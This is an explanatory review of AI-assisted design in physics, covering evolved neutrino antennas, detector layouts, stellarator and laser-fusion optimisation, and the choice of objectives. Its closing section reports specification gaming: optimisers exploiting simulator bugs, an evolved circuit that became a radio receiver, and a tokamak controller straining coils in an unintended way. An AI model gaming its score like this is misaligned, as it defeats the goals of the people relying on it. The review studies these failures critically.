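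A muon collider would leave more of the design open. Muons decay in flight, and their decay products would flood the detector with unwanted particles, so the detector's shape, shielding and timing depend on the accelerator's design. *AI Acceleration of Muon Collider R&D* (2026), a workshop report from October, notes that design studies for such a detector are often one-offs that outsiders struggle to reproduce. A program can't optimise the whole collider until physicists have connected these separate studies.

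Aarrestad and colleagues expect AI agents to help design PIONEER, a smaller experiment that will study rare decays of the pion. A small detector costs less to change, and physicists could compare its measured performance with the simulation much sooner than they could with a detector at a new collider.

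## Neutrino detectors

The largest part of a detector for cosmic neutrinos is a natural volume of ice or sea water. Physicists can't redesign the ice or water, but they can choose the sensors and where to put them. One group has used a program to design antennas for such a detector, and others are starting to use programs to place the sensors.

### A radio pulse in the ice

Neutrinos carry no electric charge and pass through almost everything. The most energetic ones, above about 10^17 electronvolts, have more than 10,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Rolla, Machtay and colleagues explain in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021) that such a neutrino travels roughly 1,000 kilometres through the Earth before it hits anything. They are also rare, so a detector has to monitor about 100 cubic kilometres to record one a year.

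A neutrino that hits a nucleus in the ice sets off a shower of particles. The shower sweeps up electrons, so it carries more negative than positive charge, and it moves faster than light does in ice. Each surplus electron gives off a weak radio wave. Because the shower is smaller than their wavelength, these waves add up in step, and N electrons produce N² times the power of one. Together the waves form a pulse a few nanoseconds long, strongest on a cone about 56 degrees from the shower's direction. Physicists call this the Askaryan effect.

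Radio waves can travel hundreds of metres through cold ice before they fade much. A few antennas near the surface can therefore monitor several cubic kilometres of ice, according to *Optimization pipeline for in-ice radio neutrino detectors* (Ravn, Pilar and colleagues, 2025).

Most pulses are faint by the time they reach an antenna, so the antenna's shape matters. An antenna without losses can gain sensitivity in some directions only by losing it in others. The Earth absorbs most of these neutrinos when they come from below, so the ones a detector can catch usually come from the sky or from near the horizon, hit the ice beneath the antennas and send a pulse upwards at a slant. A good antenna is more sensitive at those angles. Placement also matters because the cone is thin. Antennas far apart may not all lie on it, while antennas close together measure its direction poorly.

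### Effective volume

Physicists summarise how many neutrinos a detector catches as its effective volume:

[VΩ] = 4π × V × (neutrinos detected / neutrinos simulated)

V is the volume of ice in the simulation, and 4π stands for all directions in the sky, so the unit is cubic kilometres times steradians. Rolla and colleagues simulated 85 cubic kilometres of ice and 300,000 neutrinos per antenna design. A score of 4.38 means the detector caught about 0.41% of them, or 1,230. The expected number of real neutrinos detected is proportional to this score. A detector with a 20% larger effective volume would catch as many in five years as the original would in six.

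### Six numbers for an antenna

Rolla and colleagues belong to GENETIS, a project based mainly at Ohio State University. They worked on the Askaryan Radio Array (ARA) at the South Pole, whose antennas hang in holes 15 centimetres wide. One of ARA's two antenna types consists roughly of two metal cones pointing at each other. GENETIS kept this basic shape but allowed the cones to differ, which takes three numbers for each:

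| | Inner radius | Length | Opening angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | 0–7.5 cm | 37.5–140 cm | 0–11.3° |
| Best design, top cone | 2.1 cm | 89.9 cm | 0.9° |
| Best design, bottom cone | 0.3 cm | 45.4 cm | 5.2° |

This is parameter tuning, since people had fixed the shape. To score a design, the program runs two simulators in turn:

1. XFdtd, a commercial program, calculates the antenna's sensitivity in every direction at 60 radio frequencies.
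2. AraSim, ARA's own software, scatters neutrino collisions through the ice, follows the radio waves along their curved paths, adds noise and counts how many events would trigger the detector.

The evolutionary algorithm had 50 designs in each generation. It made 72% of each new generation by crossover, in which every number has an equal chance of coming from either parent:

```
            top cone            bottom cone
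parent A    2.1   89.9   0.9    0.3   45.4   5.2
parent B    5.0   60.0   0.5    1.0   80.0   3.0
child       2.1   60.0   0.5    1.0   45.4   5.2
```

(Parent B is invented for the example.) High-scoring designs were more likely to become parents. Another 6% of each generation were unchanged copies, and 22% were new random designs. This version had no mutation, and crossover only reshuffles existing numbers, so every new value had to come from the random designs.

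The run covered 31 generations, or 1,550 designs. At 12 hours per generation, that is about 15 days of computing. A systematic scan would have needed more than 100 million designs.

### The 22% gain

The best antenna scored 5.25 and ARA's scored 4.38, a gain of 20%, though Rolla and colleagues report 22%. Each design's score has a random error of about 0.2, so if ARA's score is equally uncertain, the gain is 20% give or take 7 percentage points. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance.

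The physics behind it is plausible. The evolved antenna is lopsided and, at higher frequencies, more sensitive to signals from below, where most of the pulses come from.

Reflection could wipe out the gain, though. When an antenna and its cable have different electrical impedances, part of the signal bounces back at the join. The reflected share of the power is

Γ² = ((Z₁ − Z₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂))²

so an antenna of 150 ohms on a 50-ohm cable loses a quarter. The program's score ignored this. When the team included it, and gave each antenna a small circuit to reduce the reflection at one frequency, the best design fell to 4.00. Four other designs still beat 4.38, but the team had calculated ARA's 4.38 without reflection. A fair comparison would count reflection for both antennas, and without one the 22% is only an upper estimate of what ARA would gain.

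### Antennas from building blocks

In a later project, *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave the program much more freedom. It builds each antenna from up to seven pieces, which can be cuboids, cylinders, cones or spheres. Mutation can change one dimension slightly, add a piece, remove or replace one, or move one to another side. Crossover can swap whole branches between two antennas. The program does a structure search for the antenna, but the number of antennas and their positions in the ice stay the same.

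After about 10,000 designs, the five best antennas each had only two pieces, and four of them combined a cuboid with a cylinder. The top score was 5.6 ± 0.1. The team reports that this beats ARA's antenna but gives no percentage. The score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5.25 because the simulations covered different frequencies. The program also quickly arrived at lopsided, two-sided antennas like the 2021 design. This gives some support to the lopsided shape, but every design starts with one piece on the signal wire and one on the ground, so the two-sided form was built in.

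The new work deals better with designs that score well by chance. Partway through, the team increased the number of simulated neutrinos from 1.2 million to 3 million per design and rescored the existing designs. The treatment of reflection is less clear. The team reports using "realized gain", which normally includes reflection, but defines it by the power that the antenna accepts, which would leave reflection out.

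### From simulation to hardware

GENETIS does not seem to have published measurements of any evolved neutrino antenna. In 2021 the team planned to 3D-print its best design and compare it with the simulation. It planned to test an antenna in the ice only if the design doubled ARA's sensitivity, and 22% is far short of that. In its working log, GENETIS (2023) recorded an August 2023 meeting with experts about building an antenna and, a month later, a new run to evolve antennas that match their cables.

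An evolved antenna had flown in space long before, on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for the satellites to communicate with the ground. One adjusted a list of numbers, and the other evolved a branching set of construction instructions, so it could change the antenna's structure. They built the best design from each, and in tests both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna.

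NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team mostly just had to change the objective functions. Within a month it had evolved two new antennas and tested prototypes. One of the antennas flew, and as far as the team knew, it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

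This is better evidence than anything from GENETIS so far, because the baseline was a specialist's design for the same mission and the team compared real antennas. It was also an easier case, since a laboratory can measure a small antenna's signal directly. ARA would need hundreds of events to confirm a 20% gain in neutrinos by counting them. A laboratory can check the ARA antenna's sensitivity in each direction, but converting that to a neutrino count still depends on AraSim.

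### Moving the antennas

Ravn and colleagues changed the antennas' positions but not their shape. They studied the planned radio array of IceCube-Gen2, an extension of the IceCube detector at the South Pole. Each shallow station in the array will have eight antennas. The team simulated four of them, which in the plan form a cross and point straight down. The program could slide each antenna sideways and turn it, which gave it 20 settings to adjust. The number of antennas, their type and their depth of three metres stayed fixed. By this report's definition, the program changed the layout, but only in a limited way.

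The objective function was the uncertainty in the neutrino's direction, measured as an area on the sky. A smaller area contains less background, which makes it easier to trace neutrinos to a source. To avoid reconstructing every simulated event, the team calculated the Fisher information. For a single angle α, and in simplified form, it is

I = Σ (∂V/∂α)² / σ²

where V is the voltage that the simulator predicts, σ is the noise, and the sum covers all antennas and moments in time. The smallest possible error in α is 1/√I. If a slight change of direction would alter the signals a lot, I is large and the physicists can measure the direction well.

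Because the simulator was differentiable, the program could use gradients to adjust the design. It moved the antennas apart and tilted them to about 35 degrees from the vertical. The tilt makes sense because signals mostly arrive from the side, and the wider spacing makes sense because it helps the station measure a signal's direction more precisely. If two antennas are 10 metres apart, turning an incoming wave by one degree changes the delay between them by up to about 0.8 nanoseconds, and at 20 metres the change is twice as large.

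The area of uncertainty shrank by roughly a factor of three compared with the planned arrangement, so the typical error in angle shrank by a factor of about 1.7.

The comparison is biased towards the new arrangement, because the team chose neutrinos that were likely to give a detectable signal and scored only how well the station measured them. The score would not drop if a wide, tilted station triggered on fewer neutrinos. GENETIS's score, by contrast, counted neutrinos but did not include how well ARA could measure them. The simulator also assumes that radio waves travel in straight lines, whereas real ones bend, especially near the surface, where these antennas sit. The direction of the changes is more believable than the factor of three, and Ravn and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

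### Strings in the sea

Other neutrino telescopes detect flashes of visible light with sensors on long vertical cables, called strings. *Optimising Underwater Neutrino Telescopes for All-Flavour Point Source Sensitivity* (Morton-Blake, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 layouts for TRIDENT, a planned telescope in the South China Sea with about 1,000 strings, by the time each would need to discover a source of neutrinos. People chose all 12 layouts, so this was not an AI search, but it gives an idea of how much a program could gain. The baseline layout, with strings 100 metres apart on average, would take five years.

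| Change | Effect on the time to discovery |
|---|---|
| Strings closer together | Up to half the time for some low-energy signals, slightly longer for high-energy sources |
| Strings farther apart | Longer in every case |
| Taller strings | 10–20% shorter in most cases |
| Strings in clusters | Up to 80% longer, with one exception |
| Water 20% less clear | Two to four times as long |

The human baseline performs well, and water clarity matters at least as much as the layout. A program that assumed the wrong clarity could choose the wrong layout with high confidence. However, the team changed only one feature at a time, so a search could still test combinations such as taller strings placed closer together.

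Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, tried such a search for P-ONE, a telescope planned for the Pacific Ocean. They started with 1,000 possible sites and a limit of 70 strings, which allows about 10^109 choices. As in Urania's oversized layouts, every site has a weight that can fade towards zero. The main constraint comes from the remotely operated submarines that will install and service the strings. Each string needs a clear area of 300 by 160 metres on at least one side, in case a submarine fails and has to be pulled out. The penalty for string i is

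Cᵢ = wᵢ × (smallest total weight in any of the clear areas tested)

which is zero if the string is absent or if one of the areas is empty. Six runs from random starting weights gave six different layouts of about 70 strings, each with a ring around the edge and clusters inside.

The P-ONE study is a structure search, but it reports no gain in physics because the team didn't simulate neutrinos. It also treated every site as equally useful. In the TRIDENT study, clusters made most discoveries slower, which suggests why that assumption matters. A full search for P-ONE would have to weigh safe access for submarines against the neutrinos lost in the gaps.

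Such a search also needs a fast, differentiable simulation of light. Yu, Feng and colleagues built one for IceCube's ice (*A Differentiable Neural Surrogate for Photon Propagation in Neutrino Telescopes*, 2026). It generates events 50 to 100 times faster than existing methods, but they haven't yet used it to choose a layout.

P-ONE may be the first large neutrino telescope where a program influences the actual layout. *P-ONE-1* (Aghaei, Agostini and colleagues, 2026) describes its first string. In *Neutrino Experiment Design Optimization with Machine-Learning* (May 2026), Tchiorniy and Heinrich said that the positions of the more than 70 strings were not yet final and that machine learning would help study them.

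## Fusion devices

The only mention of fusion in the coverage of the *Nature* review is KopalniaWiedzy.pl's remark that AI could help improve reactors, but the field's own papers contain much more on the subject. Physicists have used computers to design fusion devices since the 1980s, and some of those devices have been built.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), into helium and releases energy. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid wall can hold. One approach confines the plasma in a magnetic field. Another uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so that it fuses before it flies apart.

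### Design and control

The best-known work on AI in fusion is about control rather than design. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reported that they had used reinforcement learning to train a program to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak holds its plasma in a doughnut-shaped vessel. The program read the sensors and adjusted the voltages on 19 magnetic coils, which engineers had installed decades earlier. It made these adjustments thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several different shapes.

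A controller adjusts the coils from moment to moment, whereas a design program decides where to put them before construction starts. The physicists at EPFL could test the controller on a machine they already had, but testing a new arrangement of magnets requires a new machine. Success in control is therefore weak evidence that programs can design reactors.

### Why stellarators are hard to design

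In a plain ring-shaped magnetic field, particles drift towards the wall because the field is stronger on the inside of the ring than on the outside. Twisting the field lines, so that they wind around the ring like the strands of a rope, largely cancels this drift. A tokamak gets much of its twist from a large electric current in the plasma, but this current is hard to sustain and can become unstable. A stellarator gets its twist from external coils and doesn't need the current.

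*ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) explains a drawback of stellarators. A stellarator's shape changes around the ring, so its magnetic field has strong and weak regions. Some particles bounce back and forth between strong regions and slowly drift out. The worst losses are of fast helium nuclei, called alpha particles, because the plasma needs them to stay hot.

Whether they stay depends on the shape of the plasma's outer surface, which physicists usually describe with two sums:

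R = Σ Rₘₙ cos(mθ − nPφ)
Z = Σ Zₘₙ sin(mθ − nPφ)

R is the distance from the machine's central axis and Z is the height. The angle θ runs the short way around the ring and φ the long way. P is the number of times the shape repeats in a full turn. The settings are the coefficients Rₘₙ and Zₘₙ. With a fixed overall size and a standard mirror symmetry, there are 8 settings if m and n go up to 1, 80 if up to 4, and 120 if up to 5.

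Designers usually work in two stages. They first look for a surface with a good field inside it, and then for coils that can produce this field.

A good field doesn't need a symmetrical shape. It's enough for the field strength B to have a hidden symmetry, called quasisymmetry:

B = B(s, Mθ − Nφ)

Here s measures how far out a particle is, M and N are whole numbers, and the angles are versions of θ and φ chosen to make the field lines straight. On a map of these angles, lines of equal field strength form straight stripes. A particle's slow drift depends on the field only through its strength, so the particle moves as if the whole machine were symmetrical, and a quantity much like angular momentum keeps it from wandering far.

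### A landmark optimisation

Nobody knew how close a real volume of plasma could come to quasisymmetry. Landreman and Paul (2021), in *Magnetic fields with precise quasisymmetry for plasma confinement*, looked for an answer by minimising

f = Q + (A − A*)² + (ι − ι*)²

Q measures the departure from quasisymmetry. A is the aspect ratio, which is higher for a thinner ring. ι (iota) is the twist, the number of times a field line goes around the ring the short way for each trip the long way. The stars mark target values. Without the second term, the program could reduce Q towards zero by making the ring ever thinner. The third term stops it from settling on an ordinary symmetrical ring with no twist.

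The search started from a ring with a circular cross-section. It adjusted 8 coefficients, then 24, 48, 80 and finally 120, and a simulator called VMEC calculated the field for each candidate. Like Finesse, VMEC did not calculate gradients, so each step with 120 coefficients took about 120 extra runs.

In the first design, stray variations in a field of 1 tesla were no larger than about 50 microtesla, roughly the strength of the Earth's field. A second design had stripes that wind around the ring, and its errors at the edge were less than a tenth of those in any of the eight earlier fields in the comparison.

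Landreman and Paul then scaled all the fields to the size of a reactor and followed 5,000 simulated alpha particles in each for 0.2 seconds. Many of the earlier designs lost about a quarter of them. The second design lost none, so its true loss rate could be as high as about 0.06%. The first design had better symmetry but lost a few particles, because they swing farther from their starting surface.

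The comparison somewhat favors the new designs. Most of the earlier ones also had to satisfy other requirements, such as plasma stability. The first new design also had an aspect ratio of 6, against 2.6 to 4.5 for the closest earlier designs, and a higher aspect ratio means a thinner ring, which makes quasisymmetry easier to achieve. The comparison is fairer for the second, whose aspect ratio of 8 is within the range of earlier designs of its type. Landreman and Paul also ran versions with a stability requirement. Their symmetry was worse but still much better than in the older fields, and they lost no alpha particles either.

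The baselines came from optimisation programs, as they did for SHiP's muon shield. Landreman and Paul's optimiser was a standard least-squares method that did not learn from data, so calling it AI is as debatable as it is for Urania.

### From a field to a machine

Landreman and Paul calculated magnetic fields but did not determine how well practical magnets could produce them. This gap is serious because coils have caused the most trouble in real projects. Wendelstein 7-X, a large optimised stellarator in Germany, needed coils accurate to millimetres. NCSX, an American project, ran over budget and behind schedule, and the government cancelled it.

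Wendelstein 7-X works, however, and according to Cadena and colleagues its experiments have confirmed the advantages of the type of field it approximates. Stellarators are ahead of gravitational-wave detectors in this respect, because physicists have built and tested a large machine whose shape came from numerical optimisation. But they designed it with conventional methods, long before the current work on learned models.

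### ConStellaration: a public test for design programs

Cadena and colleagues work at Proxima Fusion, a German company that wants to build stellarator power plants. They focus on quasi-isodynamic fields, the type that Wendelstein 7-X approximates. In such a field, lines of equal field strength close the short way around the ring, the sideways drift of bouncing particles averages to zero, and the plasma carries almost no net current.

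Picking coefficients at random almost never gives a useful field. The team therefore drew 100,000 sets of target properties and used several methods to generate surfaces that came close to them. The simulator successfully processed about 158,000 of the roughly 182,000 candidates, and these make up the dataset. The team also set three tasks for other researchers:

| Task | What to improve | Main limits |
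|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Make the most stretched cross-section rounder | Aspect ratio, twist, triangular shape |
| Simple to build | Allow simpler coils | Quality of the field, twist, aspect ratio, stretching |
| Stable plasma | Allow simpler coils and a more compact machine | Quality of the field, twist, stability, turbulence |

The simulator doesn't include coils, so "simple" is measured indirectly, by how gradually the field changes near the plasma's surface. Where the field changes gradually, the coils can sit farther from the plasma and need fewer tight bends.

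The team tried three conventional optimisers on the first two tasks, and only one found designs that met the limits. It scored 0.969 out of 1 on the geometric task and 0.431 on the simple-to-build task, which leaves plenty of room for better methods. Part of its advantage may come from having more computing time. It used about 1,700 processor-hours on the first task and 3,300 on the second, while the other two ran for about 40 hours on four processors, or 160 processor-hours.

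The third task has no single best answer, because compact machines need more complicated coils. The successful optimiser found four compromises:

| Aspect ratio | Coil simplicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 11.9 | 11.1 |

The most compact design also violated its limits by about 10%, so it does not quite solve the problem. Someone has to decide how much harder the coils can be to build in exchange for a smaller machine. Cadena and colleagues call these results baselines, meant for comparison with other programs. The team did not enter Wendelstein 7-X or any other human-led design in the tasks, so the scores don't show whether a program has beaten the experts.

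### Learning from earlier shapes

The dataset also lets a program learn what good shapes have in common. Only 41 of the nearly 160,000 shapes met the limits for a relaxed version of the first task, and 52 met those for a relaxed version of the second. Cadena and colleagues compressed the 80 coefficients into fewer variables, trained a classifier to recognise promising combinations, and drew new shapes from the regions it classed as promising. Simulations run after the search, but not during it, confirmed that these regions contained valid designs. The method found shapes that meet the relaxed limits, but none better than the best known ones.

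A June 2026 paper, *Bayesian optimization of stellarator alpha-particle confinement using data-informed parameter spaces*, also uses earlier designs to narrow the search, this time for shapes that keep alpha particles in. It takes 187 shapes from QUASR, a collection of about 370,000 quasisymmetric designs, and fewer from ConStellaration. After filtering the ConStellaration shapes, scaling them up and adding plasma pressure, the researchers found only 14 that passed a standard stability test, so they loosened the test and kept 38.

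Cadena and colleagues calculated their fields without plasma pressure, so many of the shapes were unlikely to be stable in a reactor. A model trained on such a dataset will reproduce this weakness unless someone filters the examples first.

### How a laser-fusion capsule works

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires its lasers into a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. A round capsule about two millimetres wide hangs in the middle of the can. In the design behind the Livermore search, the capsule has a dense carbon shell 75 micrometres thick around a 55-micrometre layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, with gas at the centre.

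The X-rays blast away the outside of the shell, and the rest rushes inwards. The gas at the centre becomes a hot spot where fusion starts. If the hot spot is hot and dense enough, the burn spreads into the compressed fuel around it, and the capsule ignites.

Small flaws grow quickly during the implosion. Even the thin membrane that holds the capsule, known as the tent, leaves a scar. Designers therefore try to keep everything as round as possible, and one of their rules of thumb puts the safety margin for ignition in proportion to

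(1 − 1.2 ΔR/R)⁴

where ΔR/R is the hot spot's relative deviation from a sphere. A deviation of 13% cuts the margin in half.

### The egg-shaped implosion

A surrogate model trained at Livermore pointed to an exception. Peterson, Humbird and colleagues (2017), in *Zonal Flow Generation in Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions*, wanted an implosion that would still work when things went slightly wrong. They proceeded in five steps:

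1. They ran about 60,000 two-dimensional simulations around an existing type of NIF design. Nine settings varied: the strength of the X-rays at three times, the balance between poles and equator at three times, two other kinds of unevenness, and the density of the gas.
2. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the energy released. Peterson (2018), in *Machine Learning Aided Discovery of a New NIF Design*, lists four other kinds of model that the team tried, all of them less accurate.
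3. They defined a score, C = 10P + I. P is the share of 1,000 slightly altered implosions that still release more than one megajoule, and I is a measure of ignition.
4. An optimiser searched for the highest score, using only the surrogate.
5. They checked the winner with new runs of the full simulator, HYDRA.

The surrogate made the third step feasible. The simulations took 39 million processor-hours, or about 650 each. At that rate, calculating P just once with the simulator would have taken 650,000 processor-hours.

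The winning design squeezes the capsule harder around its equator at first, then harder at its poles. The early squeeze sends jets of gas towards the poles, and the later one turns them back, leaving two rings of swirling gas, like smoke rings. The fuel around them becomes egg-shaped. The swirling seems to tear small disturbances apart before they can grow.

| Conditions | Round implosion | Egg-shaped implosion |
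|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 17.2 megajoules | 16.6 megajoules |
| X-rays 2% lopsided from pole to pole (surrogate only) | No ignition at any drive strength in the study | Ignites with at least 5% more drive than the baseline |
| Tent scar three times the normal size, plus a 3% distortion of the X-rays | No ignition | More than 9 megajoules |

The round implosion in the simulator runs had the same average drive and gas density as the egg, so the difference comes from the changing squeeze. The round implosion is a useful human baseline but not the strongest possible one, because the team didn't search separately for the most robust round design. The egg needs about 8% more energy to ignite, so it performs somewhat worse under perfect conditions, but it tolerates imperfect ones better.

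The type of surrogate mattered because rules of thumb like the one for roundness multiply a separate factor for each flaw, so they can't show that two flaws compensate for each other. A random forest can pick up such combinations. In the egg-shaped design, an uneven squeeze early on and the opposite one later are each harmful alone but work well together.

Nobody seems to have tested the egg in an experiment. Peterson and colleagues suggested testing it at NIF by changing the balance between two groups of laser beams during the pulse. In his thesis, Humbird (2019) still described the eggs as a class of "implosion simulations". The team applied for a patent, *Asymmetric Capsule for Inertial Confinement Fusion*, the next year (Peterson, Brandon and colleagues, 2020). Seven years after the first paper, Humane, Kur and colleagues (2024) were refining the shape in *Exploring robust, high yield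 ICF designs using Bayesian optimization*, again with two-dimensional simulations.

Those simulations assume that the implosion is symmetric around its axis. Real flaws aren't symmetric, and three-dimensional motion might break up the swirling rings, so Peterson and colleagues made three-dimensional simulations a top priority.

### Predicting ignition

On 5 December 2022, NIF for the first time produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target. The lasers supplied 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.1, according to *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024). Days earlier, a Livermore model had predicted that the shot would probably succeed. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, August 2025) describes the model.

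Digital Watch's *Scientists used AI model to anticipate fusion success ahead of experiment* reports a predicted probability of success of about 74%. The model combined more than 150,000 simulations with results from real shots, which helped it account for differences between simulated and real implosions.

One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, because the 74% assigned to the outcome is only about one and a half times the 50% that a coin toss would give it. The model also predicted the result of a shot that people had already designed, so it did not design the experiment.

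A good predictor can still help with design, because a program can search for the shot with the best predicted result. *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan* describes a Livermore project, IceCap, that does something close to this on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. IceCap uses data from past shots to estimate how much the capsule and laser will vary, then looks for an implosion that releases a lot of energy despite the variation. Livermore plans to test the design at NIF.

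### Agents that run the simulations

Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, used language models for much of the work around such a search. Separate agents plan, choose designs, edit the simulator's input files, send jobs to the supercomputer and train a surrogate. In the main example, the surrogate was trained on 3,000 simulations of capsules with layers of different thicknesses.

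The design agent looked at plots of temperature and density from the surrogate, reasoned about what had worked, and picked 20 new designs. Its first designs failed to ignite. In the ninth round, all 20 exceeded the ignition threshold.

Shachar and colleagues concede that a conventional optimiser would have managed this too. They see the benefit in flexibility, since a physicist can discuss the search with the agent or give it new findings from the literature. They did not compare the final capsule with a human design. The simulations were also one-dimensional, so every capsule in them was a perfect sphere and the agent could not have discovered the egg shape.

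### How much of this is new design

| Work | What the program chose | Human design for comparison | Built or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landreman and Paul | 120 numbers for the plasma's surface | Eight earlier fields, themselves optimised by computer | No |
| Cadena and colleagues | 80 numbers for the plasma's surface | None | No |
| Peterson and colleagues | Nine settings for the X-rays and gas | Round implosion based on a NIF design | Apparently not |
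| Shachar and colleagues | Thicknesses of the capsule's layers | None | No |

None of the four is a clear case of structure search. The stellarator work comes closest, because varying 120 coefficients can turn a plain ring into something that looks like a different machine. But people fixed the number of repeats and the type of symmetry in each search, and left the coils for later. A program that also chose how many coils to use and where to put them would be searching over layouts in the full sense.

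The egg-shaped implosion is the most surprising of the four results because it contradicted a rule that designers relied on. It came from tuning nine settings, without a new layout.

Laser fusion will probably give the first experimental answer, because NIF can try a new pulse on a familiar kind of capsule, while a new stellarator takes many years to build. LLNL (2026), the laboratory's annual report, describes a planned upgrade of the laser from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. This 18% increase would more than cover the extra 8% the egg needs, even if the round version needed the laser's full current energy.

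## Who sets the goal, and what happens when it is set badly

The Livermore physicists who found the egg-shaped implosion ranked their designs by the score C = 10P + I, where P is the share of slightly flawed implosions that still work and I measures ignition. The team chose the number 10, which no law of physics determines, and so decided how much robustness was worth compared with ignition. Every design search depends on choices like this, and a bad choice can produce a useless design even when the search runs perfectly.

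### What people decide before the search

Before Urania could search for gravitational-wave detector designs, Krenn and colleagues had to choose the components, the objective function, the constraints and the simulator. They also had to choose a scientific question, namely which signals to look for, and that choice fixed the frequency ranges in the score.

Details that look minor can change the goal. Suppose a program scores a detector at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 hertz and weights them equally. If the frequencies are evenly spaced, only two are below 100 hertz. Feng and colleagues space theirs logarithmically, which puts 29 below 100 hertz. Reducing noise in that range, where heavy black holes merge, would count about 15 times as much with logarithmic spacing, although both scores fit the description "a good broadband detector".

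The limits in a paper also have to match those in the program. Krenn and colleagues list a maximum of two kilowatts for light passing through an optical element, but the penalty in their loss function starts at around five kilowatts. One figure may be a misprint. If both are right, a design could exceed the stated limit with little penalty.

### The same designs under different scores

The small laboratory with one laser, two mirrors and a detector shows what happens when the score includes tolerance. The physicist wants the detector reading to change as much as possible when a mirror moves. The table gives this change as a percentage of the full light per nanometre of mirror movement, for mirrors that reflect 90% or 99%. The planned distance between the mirrors is slightly longer than the distance that lets the most light through.

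| | 90% mirrors | 99% mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors exactly at the planned distance | 7.3 | 76 |
| Mirrors 3 nanometres too far apart | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Worst case within 3 nanometres either way | 4.8 | No usable reading |

The 99% mirrors perform ten times better when perfectly aligned, but worse with an error of three nanometres. In the worst case, the reading passes its peak and starts to fall where it should rise, so the physicist can't tell which way the mirror moved.

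Including cost can also change which design ranks first. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write programs that arrange solar cells in three dimensions to catch more light in the morning and evening. The baseline was an open cube that another group had published in 2012, with cells on the floor and four walls. The table gives each structure's energy over one June day in Boston, with a flat panel set at 100. The last two columns subtract an invented price for each unit of cell area, with one unit equal to the flat panel's area.

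| Structure | Cell area | Energy | Energy minus 20 per unit | Energy minus 60 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 100 | 80 | **40** |
| Two walls and a roof | 3 | 199 | **139** | 19 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 224 | 124 | −76 |
| Box open to the south, with a divider | 5 | **230** | 130 | −70 |

All three columns use the same simulated physics. The most elaborate structure scores highest when there is no penalty per cell, the walls and roof score highest with a moderate penalty, and the flat panel scores highest with a high one.

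### Designs that exploit the simulator

The first search by Brenner and colleagues found structures that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but the best valid structure collects only 2.3 times as much. Part of the excess came from panels that floated in mid-air, because nobody had written a rule that panels need support.

Once the team had banned floating panels, the search began producing overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. This time the fault was in the simulator, which follows light in small numerical steps. It missed some surfaces that were very close together, so light passed through solid panels and several of them collected the same sunlight.

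A coding agent and a human expert inspected the winners, corrected the score or the simulator, and ran the search again. The rule against floating panels now requires every panel to connect to the ground through shared corners. It does not check strength, so a panel that hangs by one corner would still pass. Before the corrections, the floating structures seemed to beat the open cube by nearly 80%, but the best valid structure with the same cell area beats it by 2.9%.

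A similar gap affected Urania's designs. When its score covered too few frequencies, it placed very narrow resonances exactly on them. Finesse may have calculated each point correctly, but the detector would have performed poorly at all the frequencies in between.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour. In many of them, an optimiser exploited a loophole as readily as it would have used a good idea, because both raise the score. In one computer-game test, a more capable program found a loophole that earlier programs had missed. A simulator that human designers have used successfully for years may therefore still contain errors that a strong search will find.

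*NeutronGym* (2026) has language-model agents design neutron instruments and scores the designs with a ray tracer instead of another language model. It argues that such a reward "cannot hallucinate". This is an advantage over a language-model judge, but the solar-cell search shows that a ray tracer can still be wrong.

### Designs that meet the wrong goal

A score can also reward the wrong thing when there is no simulator to exploit. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm on real electronics. They wanted it to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats steadily, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency to see what the algorithm would do without them.

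To help the search get started, they gave some credit for any output, even noise. They measured each circuit for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. The circuit would presumably have scored badly in a room without those computers.

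An early version of the tokamak controller that DeepMind and EPFL developed met its written goal too, but in a way the physicists didn't want. Dharna and colleagues report that it kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No engineer at EPFL would have used the coils like that, so nobody had thought to forbid it. Someone spotted the strain before anything broke, so the repair was easy. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

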